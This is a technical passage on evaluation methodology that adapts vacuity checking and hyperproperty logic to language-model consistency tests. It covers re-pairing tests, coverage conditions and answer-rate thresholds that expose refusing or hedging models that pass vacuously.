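1. Replace the answer condition with "false". The rule becomes "the model never answers both questions in a related pair". The refusing model still passes, which exposes it. If a model fails, every related pair that it answered is a witness: an actual case in which the rule required something and the model complied.
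2. Replace the question relation with "true". The rule now requires compatible answers to every two questions that the model answered, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. A model that always says "yes" still passes the paraphrase rule, because it gives the same answer about the museum's opening days and the length of the Nile. A model that always says "50%" still passes the negation rule, because any two of its answers sum to 1.
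3. Replace the guard with "true", which turns the rule into its unguarded version.

All five models in this table pass the guarded paraphrase rule. The informed models give different answers to at least some questions.

| Model | Answer condition replaced with "false" | Question relation replaced with "true" | Guard replaced with "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | still passes | still passes | still passes |
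| Informed, but declines every paraphrase | still passes | fails | fails |
| Always "yes" or always "50%" | fails | still passes | still passes |
| Informed, answers everything | fails | fails | still passes |
| Informed, sometimes declines one question of a pair | fails | fails | fails |

The model that declines every paraphrase may be very useful, but its pass gives no information about its consistency, since the tester never had two answers to compare. To tell it apart from the refusing model, the tester can change two parts of the specification at once. *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2004) calls parts of a formula mutually vacuous if they can all change together without affecting the result. Replacing the answer condition with "false" and the question relation with "true" gives "the model never answers any two questions". The refusing model still passes, but the model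 that declines paraphrases fails because it answered the original questions.

For the three museum rules, replacing the question relation identifies constant models and no others, provided that the model answered at least three questions. Under the altered paraphrase rule, every two answers must be equal. Under the altered consequence rule, p(A) ≤ p(B) must hold in both orders, so the answers must again be equal. Under the altered negation rule, any three answers a, b and c must satisfy a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1, so all three must be 0.5. A model limited to "yes" and "no" can't pass the altered negation rule, because at least two of any three answers must match.

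### Flags to ignore and passes to doubt

A single case can decide any of these checks. If a model declines 999 of 1,000 related pairs and answers the last one compatibly, it fails the version of the rule whose answer condition is "false", so its pass is not vacuous under the definition. One confident forecast can also keep a pass from counting as vacuous when the forecaster otherwise always forecasts 0.5. The tester should therefore report the number of witnesses along with the verdict, and decide separately what answer rate to require.

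Counting witnesses takes almost no extra work. Ball and Kupferman point out that when the specification is an ordinary deterministic program, the tester can mark each branch the tests reach, and any branch still unmarked at the end made no difference to the pass. In a consistency checker, the equivalent is a counter on the line that compares the two answers.

They also distinguish strong vacuity, which is a fact about the system, from weak vacuity, which depends on the tests. Testing a language model on a sample of questions can establish only weak vacuity. If the model declined all 200 questions in a test about prescription drugs, it may decline everything, or the tester may have chosen 200 questions that it was right to decline. Asking more questions, on other subjects, would show which explanation is correct.

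The guard column of the table shows the opposite problem. If a model answers every question, removing the guard can't change the result, so the definition flags the pass as vacuous. This is harmless, because the guard was there in case the model declined something, and it never did. Hardware engineers have had the same trouble. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, note that people who verify systems don't regard every vacuity as a problem, and that some definitions may make them wait a long time for results that don't interest them. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) had already argued that the existing definitions were too broad. These papers seem to conflict with IBM's earlier report that vacuous passes always pointed to real problems. One likely reason is that the IBM method tested selected subformulas, and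 a tool that tests all of them will raise more flags that don't matter.

Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time, such as a request followed by a cancellation. In their experience it always indicated a problem, and computing it added very little to the running time. For a guarded consistency rule, antecedent failure means that the model never answered both questions in a related pair. The first substitution detects this. A tester who checked only for antecedent failure would avoid the harmless flags but miss every constant model, since a constant model answers every question. It is better to test the question relation too, and to ignore a flag on the guard when the model answered everything.

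### Whether the theorem covers rules about several runs

Beer and colleagues proved their theorem for any logic with polarity, where weakening a given operand of an operator either always weakens the result or always strengthens it. A guarded rule uses "for all runs", "and" and "if–then". The last two behave as they do in the request formula. "For all runs" has positive polarity, because if a statement holds for every pair of runs, so does any weaker statement. The three-step argument about "false" therefore also works for a consistency rule, one pair of runs at a time.

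Another, more roundabout proof uses Clarkson and Schneider's reduction to turn the rule into an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system. The original theorem then applies directly to that property.

There appears to be no published theory of vacuity for hyperproperties, so the application to consistency rules is new and rests on these two arguments. Existing tools for hyperproperties address related problems. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, present FOLHyper, which checks whether a hyperproperty contradicts itself and whether one hyperproperty implies another. *Explaining hyperproperty violations* identifies the events that caused a system to violate a hyperproperty, so it explains failures rather than checking passes for vacuity.

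Later researchers disagreed about what should count as vacuous, but mostly about parts that occur more than once. For example, "always, if b, then b" is true whatever b means. Replacing only the second b with "false" gives "b is never true", which may well fail, so testing single occurrences can wrongly suggest that b matters. Armoni and colleagues (2003) proposed replacing every occurrence of b at once with a new proposition that may be true or false at each moment. They also argued that adding irrelevant details to the model should not change a verdict of vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, showed that the proposal fails this standard in logics that describe branching futures, and they repaired it. Their definition agrees with the original definition whenever the part occurs only once. In a guarded rule, the question relation and the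 answer condition each occur once, so the tester doesn't have to choose between definitions. The choice would matter if the tester wrote the negation rule as "A gets 'yes' and B does not, or B gets 'yes' and A does not" and then tested the part "A gets 'yes'", which occurs once plain and once negated.

A specification can also be vacuous before anyone has a model to test. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. They prove that this happens exactly when the specification is equivalent to a version of itself in which one part has been made irrelevant. One of their examples requires a grant eventually if the device is busy, and also if it isn't, so the mention of "busy" has no effect. They conclude from experience with model checking that no single definition of vacuity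 is best, and they let the user choose among several.

Something similar could easily happen to a specification for a language model. Suppose it tells the model to decline every question about drug dosages, and also contains a guarded consistency rule for those questions. Any model that obeys the instruction passes the consistency rule without answering any of them. The specification's author can detect this by checking whether the full specification implies the version of the consistency rule with "false" as the answer condition. For rules that begin only with "for all runs", Finkbeiner and Hahn show that a computer can always decide such an implication, provided the rules are written in HyperLTL, a temporal logic for hyperproperties. Beutner and Finkbeiner found their tool particularly good at proving formulas contradictory. The check needs this kind of proof because one formula implies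 another exactly when the first contradicts the negation of the second.

The guarded negation rule on its own is not inherently vacuous, because an informed model that answers both questions satisfies it non-vacuously. But a model that refuses to answer also satisfies it, so checking for inherent vacuity does not replace testing the specification on uninformative models.

### Swapping the subjects

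Replacing the whole question relation is too crude a test to expose the coin-toss and all-false forecasters. The coin-toss forecaster gives 0.5 to a basic statement and 0.25 to a conjunction, which don't sum to 1. The all-false forecaster gives 0 to every basic statement, so its forecasts for two basic statements don't sum to 1 either. Both forecasters fail the altered negation rule, so by the strict definition their passes are not vacuous with respect to the question relation.

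But the question relation has parts of its own. "B is the negation of A" means that B has the form of a negated statement and that the statement it negates is A. Kupferman and Vardi's extension lets the tester replace any part, so the tester can keep the first condition and replace the second with "true". The altered rule requires the probability of any statement and the probability of any *other* statement's negation to sum to 1. An informative forecaster should fail this rule badly, but the coin-toss and all-false forecasters still pass.

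Here is how to turn this into a test for a model that the tester can only query from outside, called the re-pairing test:

1. Ask the model both questions in each related pair, save the answers and compute the pass rate among the pairs that it answered. This is the matched rate.
2. Combine the first answer from each pair with the second answer from every other pair. A list of n pairs gives n(n − 1) new combinations.
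3. Remove any combination whose subjects happen to be related, such as two questions about the same election.
4. Apply the same rule, with the same tolerance, to the combinations that remain. This is the re-paired rate.
5. Compare the two rates. If they are about equal, it made no difference to the result whether the two questions were about the same thing.

The test needs no further model calls. It also suits existing benchmarks, because testers such as Paleka and colleagues build most related questions directly from the originals and so already know which answers belong together. For rules about three or four questions, the tester swaps one question for another of the same logical form, such as "A and B" for "C and D".

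Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities:

| Statement | Statement | Negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum will open on Monday | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The bridge will reopen by June | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| The river will flood this spring | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The mayor will win re-election | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All four pairs pass if each sum must be less than 0.1 away from 1. Combining the museum statement with the negation of the bridge statement gives 0.90 + 0.35 = 1.25, which fails. The other eleven combinations also fail. The closest to passing is the mayor statement with the negated flood statement, at 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15. The next table compares this forecaster with four others.

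| Forecaster | Matched pairs that pass | Re-paired combinations that pass | Average distance of the sum from 1, matched and re-paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, as above | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 0.025 and 0.383 |
| Informed about the museum, otherwise 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Coin-toss | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 0 and 0 |
| All-false | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 0 and 0 |
| Declines everything | none answered | none answered | – |

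On matched pairs alone, the informed forecaster has the worst average of the four that answered. The re-paired results reverse the order.

The coin-toss and all-false forecasters will get the same rates before and after the swap on all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Their answers depend only on a question's logical form, which the swap preserves, so the answers don't change. By the same argument, the uniform forecaster that would have beaten every model in Andrews and Sarkar's betting test also passes vacuously. It gives each range of returns the same probability for every stock, so the tester can take an event from one stock and its complement from another, and the two probabilities will still sum to 1.

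A matched rate can mean little by itself. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) tested language models on several tasks, including deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A small ELECTRA model labelled every pair "equivalent" and scored 100% on consistency, although the paper remarks that the model was incapable of understanding language. Comparing its labels for two different sentence pairs would also have given 100%.

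The re-paired rate can also reveal partial hedging. Suppose a forecaster has 100 pairs and answers 0.5 to both questions in 90 of them. If combinations involving its other answers never pass by accident, 90 × 89 = 8,010 of the 9,900 re-paired combinations pass, or 81%. Under the same assumption, if a share h of the pairs is hedged, the re-paired rate is roughly h². A matched rate of 100% and a re-paired rate of 81% therefore suggest that the forecaster gave uninformative answers to around nine in ten pairs.

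With few pairs, a difference could be due to chance. The tester can check by randomly reassigning the negations to the statements many times and counting how often the total violation is as small as in the true assignment. The four pairs above allow 24 assignments, and the true one has the smallest total violation, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

### How to read the gap

An accurate model can also have a small gap if most of the correct answers are the same. For example, a yes/no model that is always correct might be tested with the negation rule on 100 statements, 95 of which are true. A re-paired combination passes whenever its two statements are both true or both false, which is the case for 8,950 of the 9,900 combinations, so the gap is less than 10 percentage points. With 50 true statements and 50 false ones, the same model would have a re-paired rate of 49.5% and a gap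 of about 50 points. Forecasts of rare events cause a similar problem, because an expert who gives each event a probability between 1% and 5% looks much like the all-false forecaster. The tester should choose questions to which an accurate model would give varied answers.

The pass rate on re-paired combinations also depends on the rule. An informed forecaster that fails every re-paired combination under Negation may pass half or more under Consequence, because one of two unrelated probabilities is always at least as high as the other. Gaps are therefore comparable between models on the same rule and questions, but not between rules.

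A large gap between the matched and re-paired rates doesn't prove that the model knows anything. Consider a program that says "yes" if a statement has an even number of letters and "no" if it has an odd number, and always gives the negation the opposite answer. Its matched rate on the negation rule is 100%. If half the statements have an even number of letters, its re-paired rate is about 50%, the same as for the model that knows everything. The re-pairing test correctly shows that the program's answers depend on the statement, but they depend on its spelling rather than on the facts. A tester with only this program's answers and no known facts can't distinguish it from an expert. Peer prediction, a family of methods for scoring reports that nobody can verify, also compares matched with mismatched questions, but it uses reports from more than one respondent.

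## Choosing the logical form of the added condition

When a tester finds an uninformative model that passes, the specification needs another condition. Adding another guarded rule, such as one about double negation or conjunctions, can't exclude a model that declines everything, because that model passes every guarded rule. Forcing a model to answer requires a condition with a different logical form.

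### Why removing runs never breaks a universal rule

Finkbeiner and Hahn prove that if a set of runs satisfies a formula whose only quantifiers are "for all runs", then any single run from the set satisfies it on its own, because the formula holds for every choice of runs, including choosing the same run each time. One of their examples requires b to be always true in the first run and always false in the second. No system can satisfy it, because the first and second runs may be the same run.

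Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset-closed if it still holds when runs are removed, and prove that every safety hyperproperty is subset-closed. This is useful to programmers who start from a design with many possible behaviours and remove some at each step, since no step can break such a property. But it is a weakness in a consistency specification. If we removed every run of the museum model except the one about Monday, the model would pass the negation rule because there would be no negated question left to compare.

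Adding "there is" to a rule doesn't always help. In *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications*, Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022) show that any safety hyperproperty of the form "for all runs there is a run" is equivalent to one that uses only "for all". The property must still hold when all runs except those being compared are removed, so the run required by "there is" must be one of the compared runs.

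A deployed model must respond to every prompt, so nobody can delete the run in which a user asks about Monday. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) studies systems with this requirement. It calls a formula realizable if some strategy responds to every possible sequence of inputs and all the resulting runs together satisfy the formula. It also warns that the only guarantee about a system built automatically from a specification is that it does what the specification states. Given only guarded consistency rules, such a method could therefore return the refusing model, even though the model must respond to every prompt.

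### Two results for models that must respond

Two new results, both with short proofs, extend the argument to this setting. "Decline" counts as a response here, so the model still has a run for every question.

The first result is about refusals. Suppose a model passes a set of guarded rules, and a more cautious version declines some additional questions but otherwise gives the same answers. The cautious version also passes:

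1. Take any related group of questions that the cautious version answered in full.
2. The original model answered all of them too, and gave the same answers.
3. The original model passes, so those answers are compatible.
4. In every other group, the cautious version declined at least one question, so the guarded rule doesn't apply.

The cautious version can go on declining questions until it declines everything, and it will pass at every stage.

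The same argument shows that extra refusals can never add a violation. Suppose a model answers 100 separate pairs of questions and violates the rule on ten of them. If it declines one question in each of those ten pairs, it removes every violation and still answers 190 of the 200 questions. But refusals can raise the violation rate. If the model instead declines 50 pairs that it had answered consistently, ten violations remain among 50 answered pairs, and the rate rises from 10% to 20%.

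The proof assumes that declining to answer one question does not change the other answers. This is true of a filter that withholds some replies, but may not be true of a model retrained to refuse more often, or of one whose input includes its earlier replies in the same conversation.

The second result is about models that sample their answers. Suppose a model can give several answers to the same question and passes a set of universal rules whichever answers it gives. Then a narrower version that keeps at least one of those answers for each question and adds no new ones also passes, because the original could have produced any combination of answers the narrower version gives. This proof works with or without guards.

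For example, a rule might require that answers to paraphrases never contradict each other. A model asked when the museum opens on Monday sometimes replies "at nine", sometimes "in the morning" and sometimes "at some point during the day". A version that always gives the last reply passes, although that reply tells the visitor almost nothing. If training leads a model to give only its vaguest answers in this way, checking the rule will not reveal that the answers have become less informative.

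The second result doesn't extend to rules about averages. Imel and Qi's forecaster, which reports 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, passes a negation test on averages. If it keeps only its 0.8 reports for both a claim and its complement, the averages sum to 1.6 instead of 1. Similarly, in Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs, removing the quick responses can push the mean over the limit.

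### What unguarded rules exclude, and what they cost

The negation rule excludes the refusing model only when the guard is removed. It excludes "always yes" and "always no" with or without the guard. A universal rule can therefore force a model to answer if refusals count as wrong answers.

Requiring one TRUE and one FALSE for each hypothesis and its negation also penalises a warranted "I don't know". On the 204 FOLIO logic problems, a perfect solver would return UNKNOWN for the 69 undetermined hypotheses and for their negations. The rule would count all 69 pairs, or 34% of the total, as violations, which the solver could avoid only by guessing.

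If the author relaxes the rule so that two warranted refusals count as compatible, it must accept every pair of refusals, unless its question relation also specifies which questions the model should be able to answer. This is because the answer condition depends only on the answers, and two refusals look the same whether the questions were unanswerable or about the capital of France. Consistency alone doesn't determine which questions the model should be able to answer.

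### Four forms of condition

This table compares four conditions that an author could add. The last column assumes an unlimited supply of questions. With a fixed list and one saved answer per question, the tester can check all four completely.

| Condition | Logical form | Simple models it excludes | Easiest way to satisfy it without being informative | What a finite log can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
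| Some related pair is answered | there are two runs | refusing | answer one pair and decline the rest | that it holds |
| Every question in this set is answered | for all runs, taken singly | refusing | always answer "yes" or 0.5 | that it fails |
| At least this share is answered | a count of runs | refusing | answer "yes" or 0.5 often enough | neither |
| For every subject, a comparable one gets a different answer | for all runs there is a run | refusing, constant, hedging | give two different answers in each group | neither |

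The existential condition is the easiest to meet, because a single answered pair satisfies it even if the model declines every other pair. In vacuity checking, such a pair is called a witness. The specification's author can strengthen the condition by requiring two questions with different answers. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for noninterference, a security property under which changing only a secret input never changes the public output. If the subject of the question is treated as the secret input and the answer as the public output, every constant model satisfies noninterference. The formula's negation is true if changing the subject changes the answer at least once, so no constant model satisfies it.

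The condition "every question in this set is answered" applies to each run separately, so a single refusal proves that the model fails. The set must therefore contain only questions that the model ought to answer. A model that meets this condition can't avoid a guarded negation rule by declining questions in the set. Together, the condition and the rule exclude models that always decline, always say yes or always say no, without penalising warranted refusals outside the set. The coin-toss forecaster and a model that always answers 0.5 still pass.

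Requiring a model to answer a minimum share of questions allows some refusals without specifying which. Clarkson and Schneider treat similar requirements in service contracts, such as the percentage of requests that a system handles on time, as hyperproperties when they cover all of the system's runs. They classify a limit on mean response time as hyperliveness, meaning that later runs can always make up for a bad start. A minimum answer rate over an endless supply of questions is also hyperliveness. After 1,000 straight refusals, a model can still reach 90% by answering the next 9,000 questions, but on a fixed list of 1,000 questions, the 101st refusal makes 90% impossible.

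It also matters whether the author counts questions or pairs. A model that answers every original question and declines every paraphrase has an answer rate of 50% but no answered pairs. If the answer rate is at least 90%, a test with 1,000 separate pairs, or 2,000 questions, contains at most 200 refusals, so the model answered both questions in at least 800 pairs.

Counting is awkward in HyperLTL, which puts "for all runs" and "there is a run" in front of an ordinary temporal formula. To say that at least 900 different runs contain an answer, a formula needs 900 run variables and 404,550 statements that two of them differ. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) reports that the standard algorithm takes time exponential or even doubly exponential in such a number, and gives a counting algorithm whose memory use is only logarithmic in it. *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties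 Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) adds a quantifier that counts runs directly. A tester with a saved log can simply count the answers.

Without the word "comparable", the condition with mixed quantifiers is no stronger than an existential one. If the model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, every answer it gives differs from at least one of those two, so every subject has a partner with a different answer. The condition is stronger if the partner must come from the same group, such as basic statements about museums, because every group must then contain two different answers. The coin-toss and all-false forecasters fail this version, since each gives every basic statement the same probability. A program that answers according to the number of letters in the statement will usually pass.

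*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) explains why rules of this form are hard to test from outside. One such rule is that for every run there is another that differs from it at every moment. The paper proves that no finite set of observations can confirm or refute this rule when the tester knows nothing about the system's inner workings, because two runs that have differed so far may coincide later, and a run that has no such partner yet may get one. The proof relies on runs that continue indefinitely, as open-ended conversations can. When each run is one question and one answer, the difficulty is that the next group might get the same answer throughout, and a group that has had only one answer so far might get another.

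### How hard the checks are

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any system could satisfy a formula, and model checking is the problem of deciding whether a particular system does. The table gives the memory each requires. The satisfiability results come from Finkbeiner and Hahn, and the model-checking results from Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPSPACE is the corresponding class for exponential memory, and NL and L are classes for logarithmic memory.

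| Formula begins with | Can any system satisfy it? | Does this system satisfy it? (by size of system) | Does this saved log satisfy it? (by size of log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| only "for all" | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete | L-complete |
| only "there is" | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete | L-complete |
| "there is", then "for all" | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | L-complete |
| "for all", then "there is" | undecidable | PSPACE-complete | L-complete |

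Model checking becomes harder still with more alternations between the two quantifiers, and no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its complexity for all formulas. Coenen and colleagues classify model checking for universal formulas as PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, and with one alternation the known upper bound rises to EXPSPACE.

Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025) proved in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* that satisfiability for full HyperLTL is Σ¹₁-complete. This makes it much harder than many undecidable problems, for which a program can search and eventually find a solution if one exists. No program is guaranteed to eventually confirm every satisfiable HyperLTL formula, or to eventually refute every unsatisfiable one.

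These results are less discouraging for someone testing a language model. In the last column of the table, the number of alternations makes no difference. This requires a log organised as a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. A list of separate questions and answers already has that shape. A log of 10,000 exchanges contains about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare. For saved logs, the author can choose a condition that excludes the models it should without worrying much about the quantifiers.

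Satisfiability is also easier to decide when each run is a single question and answer, because the formula then needs no temporal operators. Beutner and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete in this case. An algorithm can therefore always decide it in principle, even with mixed quantifiers, though the worst-case running time is enormous.

### Testing whether the combined specification contradicts itself

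Adding conditions can make a specification impossible to satisfy. Suppose a specification requires the model to decline all questions about drug dosages, answer every question in a given set, and obey some guarded consistency rules. If the set contains a dosage question, no model that receives that question can comply. But a satisfiability checker will report that the specification is satisfiable, because a single run in which someone asks only about a museum meets all three requirements.

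The author can fix the test by requiring, for each question in the set, a run in which a user asks it. The formula then has "there is" quantifiers followed by "for all" quantifiers, which keeps the problem decidable. Finkbeiner and Hahn's procedure writes out the "for all" part for every combination of the required runs, so 200 questions and a rule about pairs produce 40,000 copies of the rule. If the number of "for all" quantifiers has a fixed limit, such as two, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

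Beutner and Finkbeiner tested the effect of such a requirement by combining a rule that secret inputs must not influence the output with a rule that the output must copy the secret. Their tool FOLHyper found the combination satisfiable, since a system with only one possible secret obeys both rules. When they also required two different secrets, FOLHyper proved a contradiction in 0.25 seconds. An older tool, which Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans (2018) describe in *MGHyper*, did not finish within a minute. It looks for a solution with one run, then two, and so on, which means it can find solutions but never prove that none exists.

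Conditions with mixed quantifiers can introduce contradictions. For example, a specification might require that paraphrases get the same answer, and also that for every question, another question in its group gets a different answer. If any group consists entirely of paraphrases, no model can satisfy both requirements. For single exchanges, a computer can always detect such contradictions.

For open-ended conversations, a checker may run forever even though the specification is satisfiable, so a timeout is not evidence of a contradiction. Beutner and Finkbeiner describe a formula that requires some run to have an event at its first step, no run to have the event twice, and for every run with the event, another that has it one step later. Only an infinite set of runs satisfies this formula, and none of the solvers they tried could prove that such a set exists. *The Keys to Decidable HyperLTL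 Satisfiability* (2019) shows that limiting the search to small sets of runs makes the problem decidable, but the search then cannot find the infinite sets that formulas like this one require.

A satisfiable specification may still be impossible to implement, because a model has to respond to every prompt, not only to those in a convenient set of runs. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a specification can be implemented (realizability) is PSPACE-complete for existential formulas but undecidable in general for universal ones. If the lists of questions and permitted answers are finite, the specification's author can avoid this difficulty by having a constraint solver search for a response to every question such that all the conditions hold. If the solver succeeds, the specification doesn't contradict itself, but the author should still read the responses, because if they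 are all 0.5, the specification admits the hedging model.

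## Setting how much the model must answer

A coverage condition requires the model to answer at least a stated share of a stated set of questions. It excludes the refusing model, which guarded rules can't do because extra refusals never break them. For a specification that covers 20 subjects, the condition might read:

> On each subject, the model must answer at least 90% of the listed questions. A reply counts as an answer only if it rules out some of the possibilities that the question leaves open.

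The author also has to specify the exact prompt, because one line can determine whether a model passes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 versions of small open language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) short factual questions. The models declined an average of 20% of the questions under one prompt, and 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Their average answer rate would meet a 75% minimum under the first prompt but fall far below it under the second.

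### What counts as an answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that can lead people to repeat misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replies "No comment" is perfectly truthful. It therefore also measures whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised.

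The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were true but little effect on how often they were both true and informative, so the prompts mostly changed how often it gave true but uninformative answers.

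Instructions for human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) draw the line in the same place. "I don't know" and off-topic replies are uninformative, while a false reply is informative if it tries to answer the question. A coverage condition can adopt this rule and add a limit on vague answers:

| Reply to "When does the museum open on Monday?" | Counts? | Reason |
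|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | no | explicit refusal |
| "It depends." | no | rules nothing out |
| "At nine in summer. It's closed on Mondays in winter." | yes | answers each case |
| "At some point during the day." | no | wider than the author's limit, here one hour |
| "Between nine and ten." | yes | within the limit |
| "The museum has a fine collection of clocks." | no | off topic |
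| "At noon." (it opens at nine) | yes | coverage doesn't measure accuracy |

Without the limit, a model that always replies "at some point during the day" to questions about opening times would have a 100% answer rate on them and never contradict itself.

The coverage condition and the guard must also use the same definition of an answer. Suppose the program that measures the answer rate counts any response as an answer unless it contains a phrase like "I can't help", while the program that checks consistency counts only "yes" or "no". A model that responds "it depends" to every question then has an answer rate of 100%, but the consistency program finds no pair in which both questions were answered, so the model passes both checks.

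Searching for refusal phrases is unreliable. Moon compared two graders with reviewed labels for 240 replies. A language model that judged the content of each reply agreed with 97.1% of the labels, while a program that matched known answers and looked for refusal phrases in the first sentence agreed with 83.8%.

### How many tests are left

A guarded rule tests a group of questions only if the model answered all of them. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions and its refusals are independent. Three of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks (AndOr, CondCond and ExpEvidence) need four answers. The chance that the model gives all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so 500 groups yield about 120 tests. The next table gives the expected number of tests from 500 groups.

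| Answer rate | Two-question rule | Three-question rule | Four-question rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 451 | 429 | 407 |
| 90% | 405 | 365 | 328 |
| 70% | 245 | 172 | 120 |
| 50% | 125 | 63 | 31 |

Real refusals tend to cluster, and the number of tests left then depends on how they are spread across the groups. Suppose a model answers 70% of 2,000 questions, which are divided into 500 groups of four. If it declines whole groups, 350 tests remain. If it declines at least one question in every group, none remain, and this takes only 500 of its 600 refusals. When no question belongs to two groups, a model with answer rate r fully answers at least a share 1 − k(1 − r) of the groups of k questions. For four-question rules, this guarantees no tests unless the answer rate exceeds 75%.

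The fewer tests there are, the less a tester can conclude from finding no violations. Let v be the share of fully answered groups in which the model breaks the rule. The chance of seeing no violation in 120 independent tests is (1 − v)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when v is about 2.5%. A tester who finds no violations can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 2.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound. A single violation would raise the bound to 3.9%. With no tests, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − v)⁰ = 1 for any v, so the tester can't rule out even a model that would contradict itself every time.

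The bound applies only to groups like those the model answered. The tester can't extend it to the other 380, because the model may have declined to answer exactly the groups where it would have contradicted itself.

An author can use this calculation in reverse to choose the required answer rate. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 tests without a violation. With 500 groups of four questions, getting 299 fully answered groups takes an answer rate of about 88% if refusals are independent, and 90% is enough however they are distributed. The author could also require 299 fully answered groups, which avoids any assumption about refusals.

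### Refusals on one subject

Suppose the 500 groups cover 20 subjects, with 25 groups each, and a model answers everything except questions on one subject, drug dosages. Its answer rate is 95%, and it answers 475 groups in full. A model with the same answer rate but scattered refusals would answer about 407 in full. If neither model shows any inconsistency, the first gets a slightly better bound, 0.6% instead of 0.7%, even though the tester has no evidence about its consistency on drug dosages.

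This model passes an overall minimum answer rate of 90% but fails a minimum of 90% on each subject, because it answers no questions about dosages. The author should fix the list of subjects before the test and make each subject narrow enough that answers on other topics can't hide a failure to answer on a sensitive one. A subject called "health" would hide the model's failure to answer questions about dosages if most of the health questions were about exercise.

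Reporting a separate result for each subject takes more questions. Even if the model answers all 25 groups on a subject without a violation, its violation rate on that subject could be as high as 11% (the 95% upper bound). About 120 groups per subject would lower each bound to 2.5%. If the tester wants to be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, a standard correction reduces the error allowance for each subject to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. That is 0.05 squared, so each subject needs twice as many groups, about 240, or 4,800 in total. If that is too many, the author can give more questions to the subjects on which silence or contradiction would do the most harm.

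The tester should count fully answered groups separately for each rule as well as for each subject, to catch a model that declines only the negated statements or only the paraphrases.

### Whether a minimum forces the model to guess

A model that must answer 90% of the questions may have to answer some that it lacks the information to answer correctly. When Moon told the 12 small models never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly. If the best of them had to answer 90% and still got no more than 61% of all the questions right, it would get at least 29% of them wrong.

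Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary benchmarks already encourage models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI's article of the same name compares this with a multiple-choice exam, where a blank scores zero but a wild guess might be right. A minimum answer rate on every question would add to the pressure to guess.

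Declining can also be a sensible response to an inconsistency. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a filter on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the filter returned the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The paper reports the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts the wrong ones, from which the other columns follow:

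| Model | Answered, without → with filter | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The filter removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one it lost, which many users would consider a good trade. But a 90% minimum on these questions would rule out the filter for all four models. The objection therefore holds when the minimum covers questions the model can't answer, and an author who wants a high minimum needs a different question set.

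The set can consist of questions that the model has shown it can answer:

1. For each subject, collect questions with known answers.
2. Put them to the model with an instruction to answer every one, and grade the replies.
3. Repeat with different wordings, and keep the questions that the model gets right every time.
4. Ask the remaining questions under the normal prompt, and require a high answer rate, such as 95%.

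Repeating each question removes most lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on 100 yes/no questions gets about 50 right on one try, but only about 3 right on all five tries. A model that always says "yes" would still get every question whose answer is yes right all five times, so questions that need a name or a number work better.

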